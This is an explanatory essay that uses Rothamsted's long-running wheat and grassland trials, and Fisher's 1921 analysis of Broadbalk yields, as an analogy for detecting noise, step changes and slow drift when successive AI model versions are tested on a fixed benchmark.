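# Rothamsted's long-term field trials as a model for tracking AI model versions with fixed benchmarks

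## What the field trials are and what would correspond to them in AI testing

The Rothamsted long-term experiments are a group of field trials run from Harpenden in Hertfordshire, England. The best known, Broadbalk, has grown winter wheat on all or part of one field every year since autumn 1843, and the same strips of land have received the same manures and fertilisers for decades at a time. The record is long enough for statisticians to separate slow changes in the land from the effects of good and bad weather.

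People who test AI models face a similar problem. Developers replace or modify their models every few months, and a model's answers to the same question vary, which could make a gradual change in behaviour hard to detect. One possible remedy is to write a fixed list of questions, give it unchanged to each successive model version, and analyse the scores as Rothamsted's statisticians analyse harvests. This is an argument by analogy, so each part of it needs checking against evidence.

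### The Broadbalk field

John Bennet Lawes, a fertiliser manufacturer who owned the Rothamsted estate, started Broadbalk with the chemist Joseph Henry Gilbert. According to Poulton, Johnston and colleagues in *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment, Rothamsted, UK*, they wanted to know how much grain such land could yield, for how long, and which constituents of the soil would run out first. Local ploughing had already divided the field into long ridges separated by furrows, and Lawes used the ridges as plots.

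Most of the strips are now 320 metres long and 6 metres wide, according to Rothamsted Research's *The Broadbalk Wheat Experiment*. One receives 35 tonnes of farmyard manure per hectare every year. Others receive minerals such as phosphorus and potassium, with 0 to 288 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. A control strip has had no manure or fertiliser since 1843, according to Rothamsted Research's *Broadbalk*. Lawes and Gilbert altered many treatments in the first eight years and then fixed most of them, though their successors have had to change a good deal. Staff weigh the grain and straw from each strip at harvest and keep dried samples. Both the weights and the samples go back to the first crop in 1844.

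By modern standards the design is weak. Most treatments have a single strip, and nobody assigned the treatments to strips at random, so a difference between two strips could in principle come from the ground. Poulton and colleagues accept that this limits the statistics but take reassurance from the size of the strips. The main contrasts are large. Garner and Dyke (1969), in *The Broadbalk Yields*, put the average grain yield for 1852 to 1925 at 6.7 hundredweight an acre on the unmanured strip and 19.4 on the manured one, or roughly 0.8 and 2.4 tonnes per hectare. That difference is obvious without statistics, but change over time within a single strip is much harder to see.

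### Why a single harvest cannot show a slow change

Farmyard manure has more than doubled the organic matter in the top 23 centimetres of Broadbalk's soil, but this took decades, with the fastest gains in the early years. Harvests vary sharply from year to year. In 1879 the manured strip yielded 16 bushels an acre, against an average of 34 over the previous 27 years, although the soil had not lost half its fertility in a year. Garner and Dyke attribute such swings to weather at critical periods, pests and birds, so they usually report averages over ten years or more. Poulton (1996), in *Management and modification procedures for long-term field experiments*, similarly warns that soil changes are often slow to appear and that a short run of measurements can mislead because the years differ so much.

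Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that declining fertility lowers a strip's yield by half a percent of its average each year, while the seasons push single harvests up or down by about 20% (one standard deviation). Two consecutive harvests will then typically differ by about 28% through luck alone, which hides the half-percent decline. Two ten-year averages whose midpoints lie forty years apart will typically differ by only about 9% through luck, while the loss of fertility will have lowered the yield by 20% of its average. The decline is then detectable, provided that good and bad seasons fall independently of each other. If bad seasons come in runs, averaging helps less. Ronald Fisher, whom Rothamsted hired in 1919 to study the old records, found a finer method than comparing decades.

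### Models, names and served systems

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on many stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets during training. Answering questions does not change the weights.

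A release is a model version that a developer publishes under its own name or date, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Some releases are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, store them and run them again years later. The rest run only on computers that the developer or its partners control. Outsiders request these models by name, and what that name guarantees varies.

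A snapshot is a dated identifier that the provider says always refers to the same model, for example `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Anthropic has dropped the dates from its newer names, but according to its *Model IDs and versioning*, a name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` still refers to one fixed version. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". Snapshots also don't last for ever. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for that GPT-5 snapshot, sixteen months after the date in its name.

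An alias is a general model name that the provider can point to a newer model. Google swaps the model behind `gemini-flash-latest` with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI changed the model behind its alias `chat-latest`, according to its *Changelog*.

Users of a hosted model always reach it through a served system, which also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text), filters, settings, software and hardware. A model snapshot therefore fixes only part of what an outside tester measures. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights behind an identifier fixed but may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, and it warns that such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

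The tester's own instrument is a frozen evaluation set, which is a list of questions given to every model with the same instructions and scoring. When the questions have no answer key, testers often use an AI model, called a judge model, to score the answers, and the judge model then has to stay fixed too.

### Why one model can give two answers

When a model answers the same question differently, the usual reason is sampling. The software picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance it allows. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which should produce one answer per question but often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave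 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", and the texts diverged further as they continued.

The cause is rounding, which can make the last digits of a sum depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects that order. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs. After Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical.

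The amount of this variation depends on the setup. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature 0 and counted the distinct answers. The count was 24% of the runs for `gpt-4o-mini`, accessed through OpenAI's service, and 9%, or two or three versions of each answer, for the open-weight model `llama3.1-8b` on a local machine. The study is small, and it counts a harmless rewording as a new answer. It also leaves the local model's variation unexplained, because that model handled one request at a time and batching cannot be the cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) lists other conditions that affect results, including prompt formatting, the random seed, and the hardware and software. A tester has to hold all of these constant, or at least record them.

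### Noise, step changes and slow drift

Noise is the variation that remains when nothing has changed. A null test measures it by comparing two samples from one unchanged model. A difference between versions has to exceed this noise before it can support a claim of change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an early example by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023. They also asked the same version again and found that its answers differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

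A step change is an abrupt shift between two consecutive measurements. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible example from an experiment that used a dated GPT-4o snapshot as the evaluator. The main statistic measures coupling between the evaluator and an agent that adapts to it. It averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, eight more runs with the same protocol and snapshot all gave exactly zero. The paper concludes that OpenAI silently updated the model. Sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the result, but a change elsewhere in the served system could, and so could a small change in answer format that the scoring software failed to read.

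Slow drift is a gradual change in one direction, small at each step compared with the noise. Two measurements cannot establish it, because they cannot distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes work by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test, but the change may have been gradual or sudden.

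A test's minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 frozen questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.5. The minimum detectable drift is then roughly 7 points at the usual 5% significance level. A decline of half a point per release would take fourteen releases to reach that size. Asking every question ten times at each test lowers the threshold to a little over 2 points. Real models answer many questions almost always correctly or almost always wrongly, so the noise is smaller than in this example, but only a null test shows by how much.

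A total score can also stay the same when results on individual questions change. If a new release gets 40 of the 500 questions right that the previous release got wrong, and gets 40 others wrong that the previous release got right, the total is the same but 16% of the results have changed. Churn is the share of questions on which a model's results reliably changed between releases, in either direction.

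### Two ways to match the field to AI

One way to apply Broadbalk's design to AI is to treat a service name as the plot. A tester puts the same questions to the same alias or product every week and looks for unannounced changes, which correspond to slow changes in the soil. Providers do change services without renaming them. OpenAI announced such an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may also silently put new or further-trained versions behind an old name.

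The alternative is to treat the test as the plot. The evaluation set and its running conditions stay fixed, and each model release corresponds to a new variety of wheat sown on that plot. *The Moving Target* (2026) follows this pattern, applying one testing protocol to three generations in each of four lines of open-weight models.

Both versions of the comparison break down over continuity. The soil on a plot accumulates change, so each crop grows in whatever earlier manure and crops have left behind. A new model release is a product that its developer has deliberately altered. It may share data, methods or even parameters with its predecessor, but it need not behave like a slightly changed version of that model.

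| Broadbalk | Service name as the plot | Test set as the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | One alias or product name | The frozen evaluation set and its running conditions |
| Treatment | Whatever the provider does to the service, often unknown to the tester | The instructions, settings and scoring that the tester holds constant |
| Soil | The served system behind the name | The state of the test itself, including whether its questions have leaked into training data |
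| Crop | The same questions, sown again at each visit | The release under test |
| Season | Sampling and server load on the day | Sampling, hardware and software on the day |
| Harvest | The scored answers from one date | The scored answers from one release |

Growing wheat removes nutrients from the soil, whereas answering questions doesn't change a model's parameters. A service can therefore drift only if somebody changes it, and what looks like a gradual trend must be a series of small, separate changes. The change can be larger with an alias, because the provider may replace everything behind it at once, as if a field's topsoil were removed overnight and its signpost left in place.

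If the test set corresponds to the plot, the model corresponds to the crop, so an AI tester wants to detect changes in the crop, and any change in the soil is a nuisance. At Rothamsted, a change in the crop can be mistaken for a change in the soil. Grain yields doubled after Broadbalk switched to short-strawed wheat in 1968, according to Poulton and colleagues, and it would have been a serious mistake to attribute that increase to better soil. An AI tester risks the opposite mistake of attributing a change in the measurement to the model. To guard against it, the tester can use a control model, an unchanged model tested alongside the others to reveal changes in the measurement itself. A stored open-weight model can serve. When part of the method has to change, the tester can also do an overlap run, a period in which both the old and new methods are used so that their results can be linked.

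Whether any of this works is a matter of evidence, and the analogy leaves these questions open:

- How much did Rothamsted really keep constant, and how did its statisticians get a slow trend out of such noisy harvests?
- If somebody plants a drift of known size in a model, does a fixed set of questions find it, and how small can the drift be?
- When testers rerun preserved releases on the same questions, does behaviour move gradually in one direction, or does it jump about from release to release?
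- How long does a frozen evaluation set go on measuring the same thing?
- Can someone outside the company tell a modified model from a modified served system, or even establish which model gave the answers?

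## What Rothamsted kept fixed and what it had to change

A great deal has changed at Broadbalk since 1843, although its value comes from continuity. Rothamsted Research (2024) reports that the record-keeping has stayed much the same for 180 years, while the experiments have changed. In *Why do we make changes to the long-term experiments at Rothamsted?*, Poulton, Powlson and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of the changes. They consider complete continuity virtually impossible in an experiment this old.

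| Broadbalk | Kept constant | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Manure | 35 tonnes per hectare every year since autumn 1843, except on land left fallow | A second manured strip from 1885, with extra nitrogen from 1968 |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | Rates of 48, 96 and 144 kg per hectare since 1852 | Higher rates from 1968 and 1985; several changes of chemical form |
| Crop | Wheat on all or part of the field, almost always sown in autumn | New varieties every few years, short-strawed since 1968; rotations with other crops on some sections since 1968 |
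| Ploughing | Normally no deeper than 23 cm | Oxen and horses, then tractors |
| Harvesting | Staff weigh the crop from each plot | Scythe, then reaper-binder (1902), then combine harvester (1957) |
| Weeds | One section has never had herbicides | Hand-hoeing, then regular fallows (1926), then herbicides (1957) |
| Soil acidity | No fixed target at first | Chalk dressings since the 1950s |

Even the treatments Rothamsted kept fixed have varied in their contents. Staff hold the weight of manure steady, but the nitrogen in a year's dressing varied between 158 and 322 kilograms per hectare from 1968 to 2016, according to the Broadbalk review by Poulton and colleagues. The fertiliser nitrogen came mostly from mixed ammonium salts until 1917 and then from ammonium sulphate until 1967. Staff switched to calcium ammonium nitrate in 1968 and to plain ammonium nitrate in 1986. Lawes and Gilbert fixed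 an instruction to the farm staff, much as a frozen evaluation set fixes the questions but leaves the served system free to change.

Neighbouring strips also contaminate each other. Within a year of starting, Lawes and Gilbert realised they should not have put the unmanured control directly against a manured strip, and they laid a wide path between the two. Ploughs still drag some soil across. In 1990 staff sampled the soil every 30 centimetres across three strips and found that phosphorus had spread about a metre into the neighbouring plots. Further in, plant-available phosphorus levelled off at more than 100 milligrams per kilogram of soil on the manured plot and 6 on the control. Staff therefore take no soil samples within a metre of a plot's edge.

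### Where constant treatment went wrong

Most of the topsoil at Rothamsted would be acid if nobody treated it. Long before the trials, local farmers dug up the chalk beneath their fields and spread it on top because it improved yields. Rothamsted's arable fields may have received as much as 200 tonnes per hectare. Ammonium fertilisers and polluted rain added acid to Broadbalk's soil every year, but the chalk neutralised it for about a century, and the wheat showed no ill effects.

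By 1944 the reserve had run out in parts of the field. The soil's pH had fallen to between 5.2 and 5.5 in the worst places (7 is neutral, and lower numbers are more acid), and by the early 1950s the wheat there showed symptoms. In autumn 1954, for the 1955 crop, staff began to spread chalk in proportion to the acidifying effect of each plot's fertiliser. The rate was 112 kilograms of chalk for every 15.7 kilograms of nitrogen given as ammonium sulphate, but they doubled the first dressings to raise the pH faster. Staff have adjusted the scheme several times since, and some plots still need chalk.

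The length of the delay depended on how much chalk the soil held. The soil at Woburn, Rothamsted's second site, is sandy and had little chalk. *The importance of long-term experiments in agriculture* (Johnston and Poulton, 2018) reports that barley yields on plots given ammonium sulphate there fell from 2.57 to 0.30 tonnes per hectare between 1877 and 1926. Parasitic worms probably contributed, but acidity became a problem within a few years of the start. A similar treatment on Broadbalk did no apparent harm for a century, so anyone judging that trial by its crops alone in 1900 would have had little reason to suspect that its soil was changing.

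Leaving the soil unlimed would have preserved the original treatments but eventually killed the wheat on some plots. Poulton and colleagues have visited long-term trials elsewhere where more than half the plots are bare because the soil is too acid for the crop, yet the managers say they cannot change the original treatments. Poulton and colleagues argue that years of near-zero yields add no useful information once the damage is established. Rothamsted limed Broadbalk and started two separate experiments in 1962 to study the effect of lime. On Agdell, another old trial, liming came too late. Acid soil had encouraged club-root, a disease of turnips and related crops, and the organism stayed in the ground after liming, so staff could no longer grow the root crops that the trial's rotation required.

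A change in the labour market allowed weeds to damage the record. Large gangs of men had kept Broadbalk clean by hoeing, but weeds were a problem by the 1890s. Many farm workers did not return from the First World War, and others left for better wages in the towns. By the 1920s yields had fallen markedly on every treatment, and Fisher also suspected weeds. The written treatments had not changed, but nobody had fixed the amount of hoeing, which also had to stay the same for one year to be comparable with another.

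In 1926 Rothamsted divided the field crosswise into five sections, so each section contained a piece of every treatment strip. Staff left whole sections unsown for two years at a time and ploughed or cultivated them to kill the weeds. From 1931 they rested one section each year in a five-year cycle. Yields recovered, but the fallows changed what the experiment measured. A figure for "continuous wheat" from this period is an average over the first to fourth crops after a fallow.

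The fallows also changed the soil. Until 1967 the resting sections received no manure or fertiliser, so organic carbon on the manured strips fell in the 1920s and 1930s. Some sections rested more often than others, and by 1944 the nitrogen content of their soils had diverged, even under the same fertiliser treatment. The Broadbalk review now treats the organic matter records as two separate series.

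Herbicides replaced most of the fallowing. Staff tried them on half a section in 1957 and extended them in 1964 to the whole field except one other half-section, now called Section 8. Section 8 serves as a control, and on most treatments the neighbouring section with herbicides yields more than twice as much wheat. The weeds on Section 8 also cause a measurement error, because the combine harvester collects their seeds along with the grain and overstates the yield. Poulton and colleagues derived a correction from samples that staff had cleaned by hand over many years. They multiplied the combine's figure by 0.944 and subtracted 0.210 tonnes per hectare, so a reading of 3 tonnes per hectare becomes about 2.6.

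Lawes deliberately applied about 35 kilograms of phosphorus per hectare a year, more than the crop removed, presumably so that a shortage would never limit the yield. The surplus built up for a century and a half. By 2000 the topsoil on the fertilised plots held 65 to 100 milligrams of plant-available phosphorus per kilogram, while official advice to farmers was to keep it between 16 and 25. The excess risked polluting streams and made Broadbalk unrepresentative of ordinary farmland. Rothamsted decided in 2000 to withhold phosphorus on some plots until the level falls to about 30. By 2013–17 it had dropped by an average of 19 milligrams per kilogram on eight of those treatments, and reaching the target may take another fifteen to twenty years.

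Unlike the acid soil, the phosphorus did not harm the wheat. But staff applied the same dose each year, so phosphorus built up in the soil and changed what the trial was testing. A dose of phosphorus can raise the yield on depleted soil but does nothing for it on saturated soil. Staff had to stop the treatment to keep the test meaningful.

### Changing a trial without losing its record

The safest way to change a treatment is to change it on half the plot. After the first twenty years of the Hoosfield barley trial, Lawes and Gilbert stopped manuring one half of a plot and continued on the other. If they had stopped manuring the whole plot, they would have had to compare each harvest with earlier ones grown in different weather. More than twenty years later, the half without new manure still yielded about half as much as the manured half, and over twice as much as land that had never had manure.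 After 150 years, it still yields almost 2 tonnes per hectare more than the never-manured plot, almost certainly because of leftover phosphorus.

Park Grass shows both the strength of splitting plots and one way it can fail. Lawes and Gilbert started the trial in 1856 on old pasture to find out which fertilisers gave the most hay. Some plots receive nitrogen as ammonium sulphate and others as sodium nitrate. Within a few years the mix of plant species differed so visibly between plots that botanists began to survey it, and the trial is now better known for its ecological findings than for its results on hay.

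In 1903 a new director had many of the plots divided in two, with more following in 1920. One half of each plot received 4 tonnes of chalk per hectare every fourth year, and the other half continued as before. The chalk dose was the same on every plot, although the plots differed in acidity because ammonium sulphate acidifies soil and sodium nitrate does not. By the early 1960s the ammonium plots had become so acid, even on their chalked halves, that their pH hardly overlapped with that of the nitrate plots. A botanist who found fewer species on an ammonium plot therefore could not tell whether the form of nitrogen or the acidity was responsible.

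Staff solved this in 1965 by dividing most plots again, into four. They add enough chalk to three of the quarters to keep the soil at pH 7, 6 or 5. The fourth gets no chalk and essentially continues the original treatment. Fixing the soil's pH instead of the amount of chalk let staff compare the two fertilisers at equal acidity. The unchalked quarters have kept changing, and Johnston and Poulton give a pH of 3.4 for those with the most ammonium sulphate.

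A further split in 1989 shows the value of the extra control. Staff stopped the nitrogen on half of one ammonium plot. In surveys from 2010 to 2012, the quarter held at pH 7 had 30 plant species where the nitrogen had stopped and 23 where it continued. The unchalked quarter had 11 and 3. Twenty years without nitrogen raised the number of species in both quarters, but by far less than correcting the acidity did.

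Splitting a plot leaves less land in each part. Broadbalk had room for this because Lawes had made the strips large enough to show to visiting farmers. By the 1970s successive divisions had cut Agdell's six plots, each 24 by 58 metres, into 384 squares with 6-metre sides, which staff had to harvest by hand. Rothamsted closed that trial in 1990.

A change in the measuring method needs a different safeguard, because it affects every plot at once. Until 1959, staff always dried the first cut on Park Grass into hay in the field before weighing it. The forage harvester that replaced the old machines collects fresh grass, which staff weigh and sample. Haymaking loses some of the crop, so the two methods give different yields for the same meadow. Staff used both methods in 1959 and compared them again in 1992–94. From these comparisons they worked out a conversion factor that links the yields before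 and after 1960.

This was an overlap run, and Poulton and colleagues recommend doing one over several years. The loss in haymaking presumably depends on the weather and on the plants in the plot, so a factor from a single summer could be wrong for other years. If it were 5% too high, every later yield converted with it would be too, and the graph would show a false step in 1960.

No single factor can convert yields between old and modern wheat varieties, because the difference depends on the treatment. Rothamsted replaced the old long-strawed variety Squarehead's Master on Broadbalk in 1968, and about twenty years later it grew that variety again beside a modern one, Brimstone, on split plots over three seasons. *Old and modern wheat cultivars compared on the Broadbalk wheat experiment* reports that Brimstone yielded 52% more grain overall. At the best fertiliser rates, its advantage was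 about 1.5 tonnes per hectare where wheat grew every year and about 3.5 tonnes where it followed a two-year break. Both varieties produced the same total weight of grain and straw, but a larger share of Brimstone's was grain.

So nobody can convert old Broadbalk yields into modern ones by multiplying them all by 1.52. The comparison is also a reason for caution about the doubling of yields after 1968. It used a different modern variety and a wider range of fertiliser rates, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, Rothamsted changed the variety, the form of nitrogen, the rotations and the use of herbicides at about the same time, so comparing harvests before and after cannot show how much each change contributed.

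Soil samples have stayed comparable mainly because Rothamsted kept the sampling depth that Lawes and Gilbert chose, which was 9 inches (23 centimetres). Ploughs of the time turned only the top 10 to 15 centimetres. In 1883 Lawes and Gilbert wrote that 6 inches might have suited the ploughed layer better, but that they had to keep to 9 so that results from different dates would be comparable. Tractors later made deeper ploughing possible, and Rothamsted has limited ploughing to about 23 centimetres ever since. Deeper ploughing would mix poorer subsoil into the sampled layer, and nutrient levels would seem to fall.

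That nearly happened in 2004, when somebody ploughed 2 or 3 centimetres too deep on a few patches, probably less than 5% of the field. Staff resampled every plot over the next three years to measure the effect and, if necessary, set a new baseline. Sampling to the same depth doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either, because manure makes soil lighter. The top 23 centimetres of the manured plots now weigh about 2,520 tonnes per hectare, against 2,880 on plots with only fertiliser. To track total carbon, researchers have to include some deeper soil from the manured plots so that they compare equal weights.

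### The sample archive

All of these safeguards work only if somebody foresees the problem or notices it in time. The archive of crop and soil samples is useful even when nobody does. Lawes and Gilbert started it because they expected chemistry to improve, and it now holds more than 300,000 samples. These include each year's crops from the main trials, soil from less frequent surveys, and the manures and fertilisers used.

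Laboratory methods change, as harvesting machines do. When they change, according to Johnston and Poulton, staff usually analyse a wide range of samples by both the old and the new method, and calculate a conversion factor if the results differ. A better option is to replace the old readings by measuring archived soil again. In 2000 Rothamsted used current techniques to reanalyse many soils collected between 1865 and 1944. Most of the long-term soil trends in the Broadbalk review rest on these new measurements, so changes in laboratory methods contribute little or nothing to a curve of organic carbon since 1865.

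The method works only if storage has not changed the property being measured. Lawes and Gilbert at first stored some of the earliest soils, from the 1840s and 1850s, while they were still moist, and these were unfit for reanalysis. In AI testing, the nearest equivalent to keeping soil samples would be to keep the models as well as their answers, because stored answers can be rescored but testing new questions requires the model.

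Researchers have also used the archive to answer questions its founders could not have asked. Ristaino and colleagues (2012) identified the strain of potato blight in tubers that Lawes and Gilbert had dried in the 1870s. At Woburn, a trial begun in 1942 to compare composts and sewage sludge as manures turned out decades later to be a record of metal pollution. Using stored samples and fresh crops, researchers accounted for about 80% of the metal in the topsoil. They also found that zinc, at concentrations then within the legal limit, harmed the bacteria that supply clover with nitrogen, and Britain lowered the limit. When a road scheme threatened the site in 2005, staff dug up the soil of all 40 plots, more than 800 tonnes, and moved it plot by plot to the other side of the trial.

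### Why Broadbalk cannot isolate the effect of climate

Rothamsted's scientists say they cannot discern any consistent rise or fall in Broadbalk's wheat yields that they could attribute to global change, even with 180 years of yields and weather records. The average temperature at Rothamsted did rise, from 9.0°C between 1878 and 1988 to 10.6°C between 2013 and 2022.

Several causes changed over the same period, so they are confounded, and the yields alone are not enough to tell which one was responsible. New varieties with higher yield potential arrived every few years while the climate warmed. Fungicides came into regular use in 1979 and higher rates of nitrogen fertiliser in 1985. Nitrogen from the air rose from about 10 kilograms per hectare a year in the 1880s to about 45 by the 1980s, and is now back to about 10. Sulphur from the air peaked at around 65 kilograms in the 1970s and then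 fell to about 5.

Even the unfertilised control strip received nitrogen from air pollution. Its yields have declined since the early 1980s, and the Broadbalk review suggests that the loss of this nitrogen may be the reason. Comparing the control strip with its neighbours in a single year largely avoids this problem, because the same air passes over all of them. But when the control strip's yields change over time, the strip alone cannot show whether the cause was the temperature, the air or the latest variety.

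Park Grass is a better place to look because it is permanent pasture, where nobody sows new varieties. Poulton and colleagues cite two studies of it. Köhler and colleagues (2010) measured forms of carbon in archived hay and found that the plants' water-use efficiency, roughly the carbon they gain for the water they lose, had increased since 1857. Addy and colleagues (2022) modelled the hay yields and found that warmer and drier years in the twentieth and twenty-first centuries had reduced them. Their model suggests that yields could fall by as much as half by 2080.

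The first result is the more reliable record of change because it comes from the chemistry of stored plants, which does not depend on how anyone harvested or weighed the crop. The second uses yields from before and after the 1960 change of method, and its figure for 2080 is a projection. Pollution also affected Park Grass. Between 1991 and 2012, as nitrogen from the air fell by about half, clovers and other legumes spread and the number of species rose, except on the most acid plots. Removing one source of confounding made the effect of climate easier to study, but climate was still not the only thing that had changed.

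### The argument against "museum exhibits"

Poulton and colleagues conclude that long-term trials "should not be regarded as static museum exhibits", and Johnston and Poulton warn against letting them become "unchanging monuments to their founders". Without changes, acid soil and weeds would have destroyed much of Broadbalk, and in the 1960s the trials needed to become more relevant to modern farming to keep their government funding. Today's farmers would also learn very little from a trial of obsolete wheat grown by obsolete methods.

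They also said that scientists from several disciplines should discuss each change at length, that a new treatment should stay in place for many years, and that questions a short experiment could answer should be left to one. Rothamsted has not always found it easy to tell which questions those are. In 2001 it converted four strips to test whether large doses of nitrogen work better in three portions than in one, partly because staff found it hard to explain to visitors why Broadbalk did not follow the official advice. Splitting the dose made no significant difference to wheat grown every year or to the first wheat crop after a break, but it helped the second and third crops after a break, whose roots suffer more from disease. A separate trial might have shown this without ending four old treatments.

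If the aim is to detect slow change, liming is easy to defend, because without it some plots would have had no wheat left to measure. Replacing the varieties is harder to defend, since it helps farmers but makes the series less comparable over time. Splitting could in principle have kept one old variety on part of the field as a permanent control, but that would have used land for a crop no farmer wanted.

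Since about 2017 Rothamsted has also run trials of whole farming systems, designed to allow changes of treatment. These are easier to adapt than the old trials but, as Rothamsted Research acknowledges, lack their continuity. On Broadbalk, scientists can still compare this year's soil with soil from 1865.

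## How Fisher separated slow change from weather in 67 years of wheat yields

Broadbalk's harvest records mix the effects of weather with those of soil, weeds and seed. In *Studies in Crop Variation*, Fisher (1921) separated these effects by how quickly they changed the yields. He took the yields of 13 plots from 1852, when most treatments became fixed, to 1918, and calculated how much of each plot's variation was too slow to come from chance differences between seasons. Then he looked for the causes of the slow changes.

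Fisher had one figure per plot per year, in bushels of cleaned grain per acre. The treatments had a few interruptions, and where he could, he used split plots to check whether these affected yields. From 1868 to 1879, for example, staff ploughed chopped straw into half of each of nine plots. The two halves yielded about the same except on three plots that lacked potassium, and for those he used only the half without straw. Anyone can repeat his analysis, because Rothamsted Research's *Fisher 1921 Broadbalk wheat grain yields 1852-1918* (2018) gives the yields. His handwritten sheets for plots 6, 7 and 8 are missing, so the archivists rebuilt those figures from the station's yield database and checked them against his published averages.

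Fisher distinguished three kinds of variation. Annual variation is the change from one harvest to the next, which he attributed mainly to weather, including its effects on soil nutrients and microbes. Deterioration is a steady decline as the soil runs short of something the crop needs. He had expected these two but not the third, slow rises and falls lasting decades, which appeared on nearly every plot and had no obvious cause.

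### Why variances add

The variance of a series is the average squared distance of its values from their mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Suppose one year's weather moves the yield by *w* bushels from its average and the state of the field moves it by *s*. The squared deviation is (*w* + *s*)², which equals *w*² + 2*ws* + *s*². If weather and field vary independently, good weather is equally likely whether the field is in good or poor condition. The 2*ws* term then averages zero, and the variance of the yield is the sum of the variances due to weather and to the field.

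Working with variances let Fisher divide the total variation in yield into shares, which he could not have done with standard deviations because they cannot simply be added. On plot 2b, which received farmyard manure, the annual causes had a standard deviation of 5.8 bushels and the slow changes 4.2, but together they gave 7.2, not 10.

### How the curve works

To measure how much of the variation was slow change, Fisher fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to each plot's yields over time. This is a smooth curve that can change direction up to four times. The curve for plot 2b changed direction four times, with peaks of about 40 bushels around 1860 and 1897, a trough of about 30 around 1876 and a lower trough around 1915.

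Plain powers of *t* overlap. Adding a *t*² term changes the estimate of the average level, and adding a *t*³ term changes the estimate of the slope, so no term has its own share of the variance. Fisher replaced the powers with terms that are uncorrelated with one another over the years of the series. With only five harvests, the straight-line term would take the values −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the next term, *t*² − 2, the values 2, −1, −2, −1, 2. The year-by-year products of these values add up to zero. For 67 harvests, the second term is *t*² − 374. Each further term adds a more complicated shape without changing the earlier estimates, and it removes its own separate amount from the variance.

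A curve with this much freedom will follow some of the noise, so Fisher needed to know how much variance each term would account for if the yields had no slow change. The multiple of a term *T* that fits best is *A* = Σ*xT*/Σ*T*², where *x* is the yield and Σ means a sum over all the years. If the yields vary independently around a fixed mean with variance σ², then *A* has a variance of σ²/Σ*T*². The term's share of the series' variance is *A*² times the average of *T*², which is Σ*T*²/*n* for *n* harvests. Multiplying that average by the variance of *A* gives an expected share of σ²/*n*, whatever the term's shape, because Σ*T*² cancels. In an unchanging series of 67 harvests, a straight line and a curve with four bends would each account for an average of one sixty-seventh of the variance.

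Payne (2006) suggests in *New and Traditional Methods for the Analysis of Unreplicated Experiments* that a statistician today would probably use smoothing splines (flexible curves built from short pieces), but that the underlying ideas would be the same.

### The manured plot and plot 10

After Fisher removed the mean and the five terms of the curve from the plot 2b yields, the residual variance, which is the annual share of the variation, was 33.2. A perfect fit to the series would take 67 terms, and he had used six, so the 33.2 is the noise in the other 61, or about 0.54 each.

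The straight-line term measures deterioration. Plot 2b's yield fell by an average of 0.031 bushels a year, which contributes 0.4 to the variance, less than the 0.54 expected by chance for an average term. The other four terms measure the remaining slow changes. Together they would contribute about 2.2 (4 × 0.54) by chance, but they contributed 17.6, eight times as much. Fisher put the probability of so large a figure in an unchanging series at about 2 in a million.

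Plot 10 received nitrogen but no minerals, and its results are almost the reverse. Its yield averaged only 19.5 bushels and fell by 0.157 bushels a year, or about 10 bushels over the whole period. That decline contributes 9.2 to the variance, against 0.7 expected from chance. The four slow terms contribute 3.7, against about 2.7 expected from chance, and a series with no slow change would reach 3.7 about a quarter of the time.

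| Plot | Yearly treatment | Annual variance | Slow changes | Steady decline | Probability of so much slow change by chance | Probability of so steep a trend by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2b | Farmyard manure | 33.2 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 0.000002 | 0.41 |
| 3 and 4 | None | 9.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.0043 | 0.0000014 |
| 8 | Minerals and the most nitrogen | 53.2 | 15.9 | 3.2 | 0.00058 | 0.056 |
| 10 | Nitrogen only | 41.8 | 3.7 | 9.2 | 0.26 | 0.00025 |

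Plot 10 may still have undergone slow changes that Fisher's test missed. Its annual swings were 33% of its average yield, against 17% on the manured plot, which made slow changes harder to detect. If its slow changes had been as large as the manured plot's in proportion to yield, the test would have found them at the usual 5% level only a little more than half the time. This problem of minimum detectable drift also affects AI testing. If two models drift by the same amount, a tester might notice only the drift in the one whose answers vary less.

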